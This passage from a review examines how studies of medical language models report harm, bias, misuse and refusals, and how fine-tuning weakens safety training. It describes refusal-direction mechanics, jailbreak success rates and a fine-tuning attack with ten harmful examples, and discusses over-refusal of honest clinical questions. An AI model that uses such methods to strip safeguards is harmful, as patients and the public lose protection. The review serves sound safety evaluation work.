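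Trials are also only a small part of the research on medical LLMs. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025, and only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. Even perfect reporting of adverse events in trials would therefore cover very little of the research.

### Studies of language models and TRIPOD-LLM

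The largest audit that draws on TRIPOD-LLM covers radiology. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 papers published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2024. They checked the papers against selected key elements of TRIPOD-LLM and of MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for studies of LLM accuracy.

| What the paper reported | Papers (of 246) |
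|---|---|
| Name of the model | 246 (100%) |
| Exact version | 68 (28%) |
| Date the researchers used it | 88 (36%) |
| Full prompts | 101 (41%) |
| How many times they submitted each query | 56 (23%) |

None of these elements concerns harm, bias or refusals, but several affect whether anyone can test for them later. If a paper identifies its model only as "GPT-4", outside researchers can't tell which of several versions to test, and a later version may refuse different requests. A model may also give a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth, so if a paper omits the number of attempts, readers can't judge whether the researchers had much chance of seeing a dangerous answer.

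Suh and colleagues also compared papers published before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share that provided full prompts fell from 52% to 30%, and nothing else changed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is poor evidence that the guideline failed, because the later papers came out within about five months of that date and, as the auditors acknowledge, many of their authors would have finished writing before they could read it.

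The nephrology review that applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies has the same problem to a greater degree. The reviewers searched for papers on 21 July 2024, four days before TRIPOD-LLM appeared online, so none of the authors could have followed it. The reviewers found that few studies addressed fairness or bias, which reflects what researchers reported without being prompted. This is a useful baseline for a later audit, though an exact number would make it more useful. The reviewers also found that many studies left out details of their data and prompts, and that authors seldom shared their code.

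*Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviews nine studies that used LLMs to extract facts from breast cancer pathology reports. The reviewers checked the studies against TRIPOD+AI, which includes an item on fairness. One study fully reported how it had addressed fairness, and six reported nothing about it.

Auditors can also narrow a checklist until little about safety remains. *The performance of large language models in dentomaxillofacial radiology*, a review of dental imaging studies, adapted TRIPOD-LLM into questions about the dataset, the evaluation of performance and the reference standard. Those questions suit a review of whether accuracy figures are reliable, but a reader told only that the studies did well "on TRIPOD-LLM criteria" might wrongly assume that the criteria covered fairness.

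### Missing figures on fine-tuning

None of these audits shows how often researchers who fine-tune a chat assistant say which assistant they started from or whether they tested its safety after fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues recorded whether each radiology study used fine-tuning but published no figure for this. Ko and colleagues classed 32 of their 74 reports as using a customised system, a category that includes both fine-tuned models and chatbots that retrieve documents. Retrieval doesn't change a model's safety training, so the combined figure is of little use here.

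An audit could check whether studies that test a chat assistant before and after fine-tuning also compare how the two versions respond to harmful requests. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* describes a study in which researchers put 80 questions about kidney cancer to GPT-3.5, fine-tuned the model on variants of the questions, and tested it again. The review reports that accuracy rose from 67% to between 94% and 100%, and gives no other results for the study. The researchers could have run a set of harmful requests through both versions with little extra work, but the review doesn't mention such a test.

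### CHART

No audit of whether studies follow CHART is available, so the only evidence comes from individual papers that cite it. Two of these papers suggest how much an audit would need to check.

*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* used the safety of the answers for patients as its primary outcome, ahead of accuracy, empathy and readability. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, whose title lists informational quality, transparency and readability, put 20 questions to each of five LLMs and reported no refusals. Having no refusals is good when the questions are honest ones about bowel disease, but it would be a very bad result on a misuse test.

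Both papers come with a completed CHART checklist. An auditor who only checked that each paper had an entry for item 10c, on harmful, biased or misleading responses, could give them the same mark. A better audit would record what the researchers counted as harmful and who rated the responses.

### Which journals require the checklists

Journals could raise these scores by refusing papers without a completed checklist, but few seem to require the AI-specific ones. The 65 trials in the earlier audit came from 52 journals. In May 2023, 28 of these journals required the ordinary CONSORT checklist, but only two, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, required CONSORT-AI. *Ophthalmology Science* recommended it.

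That count is more than three years old, and some journals have probably changed their instructions since. It also predates TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and REFINE, and no similar survey seems to exist for them. A journal that published one of these guidelines doesn't necessarily require authors to use it.

Of the 74 reports of generative AI trials, 46 (62%) cited no reporting guideline. Nine cited CONSORT-AI and one cited TRIPOD-LLM. These counts suggest that authors face little pressure to use the guidelines, since the numbers would be higher if most of the journals had enforced either checklist.

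It is less clear whether enforcement would lead to more safety testing. Ko and colleagues found that the nine reports citing CONSORT-AI covered 64% of applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. Careful teams may be more likely both to cite a guideline and to report their work fully, so the guideline may not explain the whole difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, the reports citing CONSORT-AI were clearly better on only two items, which cover how people handled the AI's input and access to the AI or its code. There was no significant difference on item 19, which covers error analysis. With only nine reports citing the guideline, the audit could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it provides no evidence that following CONSORT-AI leads researchers to analyse errors.

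Ko and colleagues think the checklist is part of the problem, and they propose that a new version name the kinds of error that generative models make. The auditors of the 65 trials had reached a similar view after struggling to decide what counted as an error for a counselling chatbot. They suggested that such trials instead report an evaluation of harmful effects, including any that affect some groups of patients more than others. If a future CONSORT-AI included this, its item on errors would be much closer to a request for a safety test.

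### High scores without tests, and tests without scores

Until then, a paper can do very well in an audit even if it contains no safety test. In the hypothetical trial that counted only slow answers as errors, the investigators could describe how they logged the three delays, report each one, discuss the inconvenience and promise a faster server. They would then satisfy all four of the questions used by Ko and colleagues without mentioning the advice to double a dose of blood thinner. The hypothetical team that fine-tuned a chat assistant and tested it only on exam questions could also get full marks on TRIPOD-LLM.

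A low score can be just as misleading, because an auditor can't credit a misuse test that the team ran but left out of its paper. A team that published detailed misuse results could also get a low TRIPOD-LLM score if it omitted the model's version, the date and the code, because the misuse results would add almost nothing to the score.

Audits are better evidence of whether other people can check a study than of whether its researchers tested for harm. Only 28% of radiology papers give the exact version of the model, so most don't identify precisely what the researchers tested. To find out how many teams tested for harm, a reviewer has to look for a test in each paper, as Zhao and colleagues did for retrieval systems, and then ask the researchers whether they ran one if the paper doesn't mention it.

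## What the papers introducing medical models report about safety

When Google introduced the medical model Med-PaLM in 2022, its researchers had clinicians rate how much harm each answer could do, and published the ratings beside those for the model they had started from. The papers introducing three later models report less about safety. None of the four papers reports in its main text how often the model refused harmful requests or honest ones.

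*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Med-PaLM. Christophe and colleagues at M42, in Abu Dhabi, released Med42-v2 in 2024. Google described MedGemma 1 in the *MedGemma Technical Report* and in a model card, a document that developers publish with a model to describe its training, intended use, tests and limits. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) covers its successor. These four releases illustrate different ways of reporting on safety, but they can't show how common any practice is, because they are not a representative sample and three of them come from Google.

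In the table, "not reported" means that the paper's main text contains no such result. For MedGemma 1, it means that neither the main text nor the model card contains one.

| | Med-PaLM (2022) | Med42-v2 (2024) | MedGemma 1 (2025) | MedGemma 1.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Flan-PaLM, which follows instructions | Llama 3 and 3.1 Instruct, both chat assistants | Raw pretrained Gemma 3 | Gemma 3, raw or chat version not stated |
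| Medical training data | 40 questions with clinicians' answers | About 950,000 examples, plus 340,000 general ones | About 400,000 text questions and 33 million images | MedGemma 1's data, plus 3D scans, pathology slides, lab reports and 34,000 synthetic user queries |
| Clinical harm | 5.9% of answers potentially harmful | Not reported | One radiologist's view of X-ray reports; a "general medical harms" test with no clear result | Not reported |
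| Bias | 0.8% of answers wrong or unsuitable for some group | Not reported | "Safe levels", no figures | Not reported |
| Misuse | Not reported | Not reported | Red teaming on general content rules, no figures | Not reported |
| Refusals | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Same safety test on the starting model | Yes, for harm and bias | Only a hate-speech test | Not reported | Not reported |
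| Advice on deployment | Not yet ready for clinical use | Errors and bias may remain; needs real-world testing | Validate and adapt first; not for direct use in clinical decisions | Fine-tune for clinical use first |

### Med-PaLM's harm ratings

Med-PaLM started from Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM already trained to follow instructions. Singhal and colleagues say that this earlier training used a large collection of tasks, and don't mention any training to refuse requests. They had five clinicians write example answers to questions that patients ask. The clinicians dropped questions they couldn't answer well, such as those with no known answer, which left 40 questions.

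Training on those 40 examples adjusted only a short string of numbers that the system places in front of every input, and left Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged. The researchers call this technique instruction prompt tuning. Med-PaLM is therefore closer to a carefully prompted Flan-PaLM than to a fine-tuned model, and its results are weak evidence about how changing a chat assistant's weights affects safety.

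For the harm test, the team drew 140 other questions from the same three collections. Of these, 100 were common web searches such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", 20 were questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 were about medicines. A panel of clinicians wrote an answer to each question, and so did Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM. Nine other clinicians in the US, the UK and India then rated the answers without knowing their source. Each answer had only one rater.

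The raters assumed that a patient or clinician would act on the answer. They estimated how severe any resulting injury could be, from none to death, and separately how likely it was. Separating the two makes sense because an answer that recommends a useless cream for a rash is quite likely to cause a little harm, while one that overlooks a rare allergic reaction will seldom cause harm but could kill someone.

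| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Missing important information | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Containing inappropriate or incorrect material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong or unsuitable for some group of patients | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, in the view of five laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM's answers seemed about as safe as the clinicians' and five times safer than Flan-PaLM's. The improvement over Flan-PaLM is too large to be luck, but the tie with the clinicians is much less certain. On 140 questions, 5.9% is only about eight answers, and a count that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 3% to 11%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for the clinicians, a difference of about one answer.)

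In the rows on content, Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's and 13 times as often as the clinicians', yet their potential for harm was lower than Flan-PaLM's. The most likely reason is that they left out much less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the training led Med-PaLM to write longer answers, with fewer gaps but more room for mistakes. Most of those mistakes may have been trivial. Raters may also forgive a mistake more readily in an answer that looks thorough, but this can't be checked because each answer had only one rater.

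An example in Singhal and colleagues' Med-PaLM paper gives some reason to worry about this. Asked how to stop diarrhoea, a clinician warned against taking Imodium if an infection was the cause. Med-PaLM's answer was longer and covered fluids, diet and when to see a doctor, but it didn't include that warning. The paper presents the clinician's answer as the incomplete one.

The researchers call their ratings subjective estimates and warn that the severity scale may not be valid for written answers. The scale comes from a US system for reporting injuries that happen during medical care, where the people filling in the form know far more about the circumstances. Even there, physicians often disagree about severity.

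The evidence for the bias figure is weaker. Raters judged whether each answer was inaccurate or unsuitable for any group of patients, and at this sample size 0.8% is about one answer and 1.4% is two. The team didn't vary a patient's sex or ethnicity to see whether the advice changed, although it recommends such tests for future work. It also didn't test for misuse, since the questions came from people looking for ordinary health information.

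### The same model on harder questions

Google collected a larger set of ratings for its next model, Med-PaLM 2. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), raters compared it with the first Med-PaLM on questions about health equity. They saw no potential for harm in 76.4% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 57.6% of Med-PaLM's. In the 2022 test, about 94% of Med-PaLM's answers were rated as having no potential for harm.

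Part of that drop might be due to different raters, but more of it is probably due to the choice of questions. A figure such as "5.9% potentially harmful" therefore describes a model's performance on a particular set of questions, and a developer could lower it by choosing easier ones.

Raters also compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with physicians' answers to the same questions and picked the one that could do more harm. They picked the physician's answer 41.8% of the time and Med-PaLM 2's 6.4% of the time, and called the rest a tie. This is an impressive result for the model, but the comparison measures only relative harm, so an answer could be rated less harmful than a physician's and still be dangerous.

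Like Med-PaLM, *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical LLMs in several languages, has raters consider both the extent and the likelihood of harm, but it combines them into one score from 1 to 5. An answer with a remote chance of killing someone and an answer with a high chance of seriously injuring someone can both score 1, whereas Med-PaLM's raters could distinguish between them.

### Why a medical model might need to refuse less

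A hospital pharmacist might ask a chat assistant how to convert a patient's morphine tablets to an equivalent injected dose because the patient can no longer swallow. If the assistant declines and recommends consulting a healthcare professional, it protects nobody, because the pharmacist is already a healthcare professional. The patient may wait longer in pain while the pharmacist looks elsewhere.

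Christophe and colleagues built Med42-v2 for users like this pharmacist, although they also had patients in mind. They wanted the model to refuse fewer clinical questions, and the case for that is strong. An unhelpful refusal harms by omission, and it may do the most damage to people who can't easily see a doctor. General assistants also have to serve everyone, so their developers have reason to be more cautious than a hospital would need.

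A toxicologist, a frightened parent and someone planning a poisoning could all ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Often the best response is a partial answer, which might explain that an overdose is an emergency and give the number of a poison centre without stating a lethal dose. A model that has learned to answer the toxicologist more fully may also answer the poisoner more fully, unless its developers trained and tested it on both cases.

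A paper that reports fewer refusals should also show which refusals remain. It would need to give results for both the starting assistant and the medical model on two sets of prompts, one of honest clinical questions and one of harmful requests on similar subjects. The figures below are invented.

| Invented example | Honest clinical questions refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chat assistant | 30 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
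| Medical model C | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Medical model D | 3 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Papers introducing Model C and Model D could both truthfully report a 90% cut in unnecessary refusals. But Model D also lost more than half of its starting assistant's refusals of harmful requests, so a hospital would want Model C. A reader who saw only the first column would not know about this difference.

### What the Med42-v2 team measured

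The Med42-v2 paper doesn't report what share of clinical questions the original Llama 3 assistants declined or what share Med42-v2 declines. Readers therefore can't tell whether the training achieved its main aim of reducing these refusals, or how it affected safety.

The exam results don't show whether the model refuses to answer clinical questions. Christophe and colleagues used seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and their software scored each question by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. The model can't decline to answer under this kind of scoring, so one that refused every clinical question in conversation could still get an excellent score.

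Six of the benchmarks test medical knowledge. The seventh, ToxiGen, is a collection of machine-written statements for testing whether a model can detect hate speech, including subtle hate speech. Christophe and colleagues describe it as safety-focused. They ran it on both their own models and the assistants those models were made from, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Three of the four Med42-v2 models scored between 1.5 and 3 points higher than their starting assistants, and the one made from Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.9 points lower.

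This is mildly reassuring, and the team deserves some credit for running the comparison. But ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements, which is different from declining to write them, and neither has much to do with handling questions about prescriptions or poisons. The comparison could have revealed a general collapse in the model's ability to tell hateful statements from harmless ones, but not whether the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

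The paper is more informative about where the models came from. Christophe and colleagues state that they fine-tuned the Instruct versions, although an overview table lists the base models under names like "Llama3-8B", which look like the names of raw pretrained models. The Instruct versions are Meta's chat assistants, which already refused some requests, so fine-tuning could have removed those refusals.

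It's harder to tell what the model learned from its fine-tuning data. The paper lists 18 medical datasets and four general ones, and doesn't identify any of them as safety data. The medical datasets add up to 547,542 examples, but the table gives their total as 952,942. The missing 405,400 examples would be almost a third of everything the model trained on. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may be an error in the total or a sign that the table omits some datasets. An outsider therefore can't rule out that any missing examples included refusals, or that the model learned from them to answer every request.

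The team intended the alignment stage to guard against unethical or biased behaviour. The prompts covered general subjects, and AI systems ranked the answers because human feedback is expensive. Clinicians therefore had no direct input on which medical questions the model should answer or refuse. The team's description of this stage would probably satisfy TRIPOD-LLM's item on alignment.

Christophe and colleagues acknowledge in *Med42-v2* that hallucinations, biases and ethical problems may remain, and promise a new framework for testing safety in realistic use. *MEDIC* (2024), which evaluates the safety and usefulness of clinical LLMs and cites *Med42-v2*, may be that framework. If so, the safety results came out after the model's release, in a separate paper that someone downloading the model might never see.

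### MedGemma's safety section

Most of the text questions used to train MedGemma 1 came from medical exams or another LLM, and MedGemma learned to imitate a large Google assistant's answers to them. If that assistant declined to answer or hedged on some questions, MedGemma probably learned to do the same, but Google doesn't discuss this.

MedGemma's training data include 3,375 questions from HealthSearchQA, which is the size of the whole collection. Med-PaLM's harm test took 100 of its 140 questions from the same collection. Repeating that test on MedGemma would require new questions, because the model may have been trained on most of the old ones, with answers.

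The nearest thing to a harm test in the MedGemma paper's main text is a radiologist's review of 306 chest X-ray reports written by the model. The radiologist compared them with the original reports, knowing which were which, and judged that 81% would lead to the same or better clinical decisions. The other 19%, about 58 reports, could have led to worse decisions. A worse decision might mean an unnecessary scan or a missed tumour, so the 19% isn't a rate of harm. The reports also came from the pretrained version of the model, whereas Google recommends the assistant version for most applications.

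Google checked whether medical training had damaged MedGemma's general abilities. On MMLU Pro, a general knowledge test, the larger MedGemma scored 60.2, compared with 67.5 for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. Google published no such comparison of the two models for safety.

Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes safety tests in which several teams tried to provoke bad responses with the product's safety filters turned off. The tests covered four categories: child safety, content safety (harassment, violence and hate speech), representational harms such as stereotyping, and general medical harms. Turning off the filters was right because people who download a model can run it without them.

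Google reports the results in one short paragraph, citing "safe levels of performance" on child safety, content safety and representational harms, and "minimal policy violations" overall. It doesn't mention general medical harms, the category most relevant to a medical model. The omission may be a copying mistake rather than a sign of a bad result. The same paragraph mentions tests with audio, which MedGemma doesn't accept as input, so Google probably adapted the text from another model's card and forgot to add the medical category.

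The card omits how many prompts the testers used and what they counted as a violation, so "minimal" could mean three violations in 10,000 prompts or, on a looser reading, three in 50. It also gives no figures for Gemma 3, so readers can't tell whether medical training made the model more or less likely to break the rules. Google acknowledges that most of the prompts were in English.

The advice on deployment is much more specific. Google says developers should validate and adapt MedGemma for their own purpose, and nobody should use its output directly for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Google hasn't evaluated the model on conversations of more than one turn. A patient could easily exchange several messages with a medical assistant, so a developer building one would have to do that testing from scratch.

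### Has disclosure improved?

In this small selection, the oldest account of harm is also the most detailed. The MedGemma 1 card covers more kinds of risk than the Med-PaLM ratings did, including some deliberate attempts at misuse, but it describes the results in adjectives instead of numbers.

Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced MedGemma 1.5 in January in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. The model's technical report contains even less about safety. Its two main tables contain 28 rows of results on exams, scans and medical records, and none on harm, bias, misuse or refusals. The report is also vaguer about where training started. It says the model is based on Gemma 3, but not whether training resumed from a raw version or a later one.

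MedGemma 1.5 scored 59.8 on SLAKE, a test of questions about medical images, down from 72.3 for its predecessor. Its developers list this drop among the model's "minor regressions", and they could have reported a rise in harmful answers in the same way if they had measured one.

Some developers still report on safety. The paper on SafeMed-R1, another 2026 model, describes its training on red-teaming prompts. Developers who promote their models as safe have an obvious reason to write about safety. To learn what other developers report, one would need to read a proper sample of papers from each year.

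One could object that MedGemma isn't a finished product. Google presents it as a starting point for other developers to adapt, so the right safety test depends on what they build. Much of its training also concerns images.

This is a fair reason for Google not to test every possible use, but a weaker reason to publish no figures at all. The assistant version answers medical questions as soon as someone downloads it, and the sample code in the MedGemma 1 card sets it up as "a helpful medical assistant". The MedGemma 1.5 report also advises fine-tuning the model before deploying it, which could weaken its refusals. If a hospital fine-tunes the model and finds that it complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests, the hospital would want to know whether the original complied with 28 or with 2. Without a figure from Google, it has to test both models itself.

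### Tests that stay inside the company

Developers may run safety tests that their papers don't report. Google's model card for MedGemma 1 describes "assurance evaluations", which a group separate from the model's developers runs before release. The group reports notable results to an internal council that reviews the release, but gives the developers only the main findings. Google may have unpublished results comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 on medical harm, and M42 may have similar results for Med42-v2.

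Published results can mislead in the other direction, because a company can choose which tests to describe. Outside tests help with both problems. For instance, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 LLMs with the same harmful instructions and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning.

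Google has a good reason to keep its test prompts secret, because developers who saw them could train the model to pass, which would make the test useless. It could still publish the number of prompts in each category and the number of violations by Gemma 3 and by MedGemma without revealing the prompts.

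## Experiments on whether medical fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning a chat assistant on harmless data, including medical data, can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. The size of the effect varies widely. On one misuse test, two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 5% and 61% of the queries. Most of the medical experiments are inconclusive, often because they lack a score for the assistant before fine-tuning.

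### What a good experiment would compare

In a convincing experiment, researchers would test one chat assistant before and after fine-tuning it on ordinary medical data, keeping the instructions and settings the same. They would use harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects, so that a model that started refusing everything would not pass as safe.

Researchers would also repeat the training with several seeds, which are numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples. Suppose the assistant complies with 6 of 300 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 60 afterwards. If five runs with different seeds each produce between 55 and 65 harmful responses, fine-tuning almost certainly weakened the refusals. If the counts are 8, 60, 15, 110 and 9, the outcome depends heavily on the seed, and a team that trained only once could have reported any of those numbers.

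Finally, the researchers would fine-tune another copy of the assistant on the same amount of non-medical data. If that copy's refusals fell just as much, the medical content would not be the cause.

### The original finding

The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, including fraud and malware, to each of two assistants with safety training, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-4 scored every response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers then fine-tuned the assistants on public datasets of ordinary requests with helpful answers and repeated the test. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5.

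| Assistant | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The share of harmful responses rose in all five comparisons. A deliberate attack raised it far more: fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 100 harmful examples brought it to 91.8%. In further tests with Alpaca, safety generally weakened more when each training step changed the weights more, but longer training didn't necessarily weaken it further.

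None of these datasets was medical, and developers have long since replaced both assistants. But later researchers found the same problem with other harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which training on school maths problems weakened Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar declines after training on maths, code and sentiment labelling.

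### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

The leading explanation concerns how a model represents harmful requests. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use an existing method to find the part of these activations that controls refusal. They average the activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over many harmless ones. The difference is called a refusal direction. Removing it from the activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

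Fine-tuning on medical questions changes some of the weights that help produce the refusal direction, which is the direction in the model's activations that leads it to refuse. Because the data contain no harmful requests, training does not penalise changes that weaken refusals. When a user later asks for help with a poisoning, the activations point less strongly in the refusal direction, and the model is more likely to comply.

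In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) measured how closely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on harmful prompts matched its original refusal pattern. Over 1,000 training steps, this measure fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 7% to 41%. But this run seems to have used a few harmful training examples instead of medical ones, and the fact that the two measures changed together doesn't show that one change caused the other.

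An experiment by Chhabra and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. They strengthened the original assistant's refusal direction in the weights of a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had been fine-tuned on medical data. This reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak (a method of wording prompts to get past refusals) from 31% to 4%. The result suggests that fine-tuning had left much of the model's ability to refuse intact but had made the signal that triggers it too weak.

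Qi and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to be more helpful may work against training it to be harmless. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) argues that some of the components that carry refusal also carry signals connected with hallucination, so fine-tuning that improves accuracy by suppressing them also weakens refusals. All of these explanations could be partly right, and none requires harmful training examples.

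Medical data can also teach a model unsafe behaviour directly, if the replies it learns to imitate are unsafe. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined HealthCareMagic-100k, a widely used collection of about 100,000 patients' questions with doctors' replies from an online consultation site. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the replies as safe. In one exchange, a patient with pain and a swollen neck after a root canal asked whether to cancel a diving trip. The doctor saw no need to postpone it and, without an examination, prescribed specific doses of an antibiotic and painkillers.

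The 28% figure probably makes the collection look worse than it is, because the rating scale is meant for AI systems and marks down "unlicensed practice of medicine", which includes prescribing a specific drug. A licensed doctor is allowed to do that. But a chatbot trained on these replies would learn to prescribe without a licence, so the low rating is still a good reason to be cautious about using them as training data.

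### Fine-tuning recent assistants on medical data

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with no harmful content. The fine-tuned model complied with 33% to 38% of the harmful requests in three general misuse tests. The original model complied with 7% in their separate analysis of refusal directions. If that figure also holds for the three tests, fine-tuning on MedQA made the model about five times as likely to comply.

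They also ran the non-medical comparison that a good experiment needs:

| Harmless training data | Compliance on the three misuse tests |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 33% to 38% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 34% to 39% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 34.5% to 39.5% |

Fine-tuning on medical exams weakened the model's safety training no more than fine-tuning on school maths did. In this experiment, the damage seems to have come from fine-tuning itself rather than the medical content. A hospital therefore has reason to worry about any later fine-tuning of its chatbot, even on the house style for discharge letters.

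Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 unscreened HealthCareMagic conversations. They then gave both models the 466 patient questions that Corbeil and colleagues had assembled, which cover risks such as overconfident diagnosis and misinformation. GPT-4 judged 62% of the Llama model's answers and 30% of the Qwen model's answers unsafe. Clinicians agreed with 89% of GPT-4's judgments on a sample of answers from related models.

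Those rates are high, but they don't show how much of the problem came from fine-tuning, because the results don't include a score for either assistant before fine-tuning. If the original Llama had given unsafe answers to 60% of the questions, fine-tuning would have made almost no difference. The researchers could have obtained the missing scores by running the same 466 questions through two models they already had.

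Before Chhabra and colleagues repaired a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b-chat, it complied with none of 100 standard harmful requests, so medical fine-tuning had not weakened its refusals on this test. By contrast, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model on general instructions clearly weakened its refusals, so the outcome must depend on the data, the training settings or the test.

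Fine-tuning may also have done some damage that the zero compliance rate doesn't show. When the researchers left out the formatting that normally marks a conversation and varied how the model selects words, compliance rose to 18.4%. This would count as damage from fine-tuning only if the original assistant complied less often under the same conditions.

Fine-tuning may affect more than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned version did worse on every safety measure in the study, including those for handling contradictions and treating demographic groups alike. Those measures concern clinical harm and bias, so a developer who checked only for refusals would miss the decline.

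All of these are small models that anyone can download. Larger ones might keep more of their safety training, but size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from a deliberate attack. When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten harmful examples, it complied with about 70% to 76% of the harmful requests.

### Misuse tests written for medicine

General misuse tests contain few medical requests, so researchers have written medical tests. Han, Kumar and colleagues published an early one, MedSafetyBench, in 2024. Its unsafe requests are based on the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics. Shi and colleagues object that it mostly takes a clinician's point of view and so misses risks to patients who use a chatbot alone. CARES (2025) tests whether medical models resist adversarial prompts, which are worded to get past a model's safety training.

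Li and colleagues designed MedHarm, a set of 1,100 queries, to be harder than the other two sets. Some queries ask for harmful information directly and others use role play. About 40% imitate a professional request, such as one for a toxicology report. A language model scored the responses. In a sample of 200, it agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe.

MedHarm was not built as a before-and-after experiment, because Li and colleagues tested models that other people had already published. But they list the model that each one started from, which allows some approximate comparisons:

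| Published model | Listed starting model | Unsafe responses, starting model | Unsafe responses, published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT (not medical) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B-SFT (not medical) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 26.9% |
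| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, a raw pretrained model | 59.7% | 23.9% |

UltraMedical had by far the worst result. Most of its unsafe responses were concrete enough to act on, and these made up 47.5% of all its responses, compared with 1.5% for the assistant. Li and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning can make harmful answers more common and more useful to someone planning harm.

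That conclusion depends on the list of starting models being correct. The raw version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe responses to 59.7% of the queries. If UltraMedical's developers started from that version, their training raised the unsafe response rate only from 59.7% to 61.2%, not from 1.6% to 61.2%. Readers can check the starting model in UltraMedical's own documentation before citing this result.

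The effect looks much smaller in the next two rows of the table. The other medical model made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses 3.2 percentage points more often than the assistant did, and the non-medical FuseChat model did so 2.9 points more often. The gap between these increases is about three queries in 1,100. Li and colleagues count FuseChat among the medical models in one passage but describe it as general-purpose in another.

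They treat Aloe as the exception because fine-tuning improved its safety, and they credit the safety examples in its training data. That explanation is plausible, but Aloe's listed starting point is a raw model with no safety training to lose. The improvement therefore shows that developers can add safety while teaching medicine. It doesn't show whether medical training preserves a chat assistant's refusals. Aloe still gave unsafe responses about 15 times as often as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

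### A larger comparison that found no overall effect

Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, using instructions for a simulated hospital robot. The harmful instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another's medication. The medical model violated medical ethics less often in seven of the pairs, and the medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower. With only 14 pairs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

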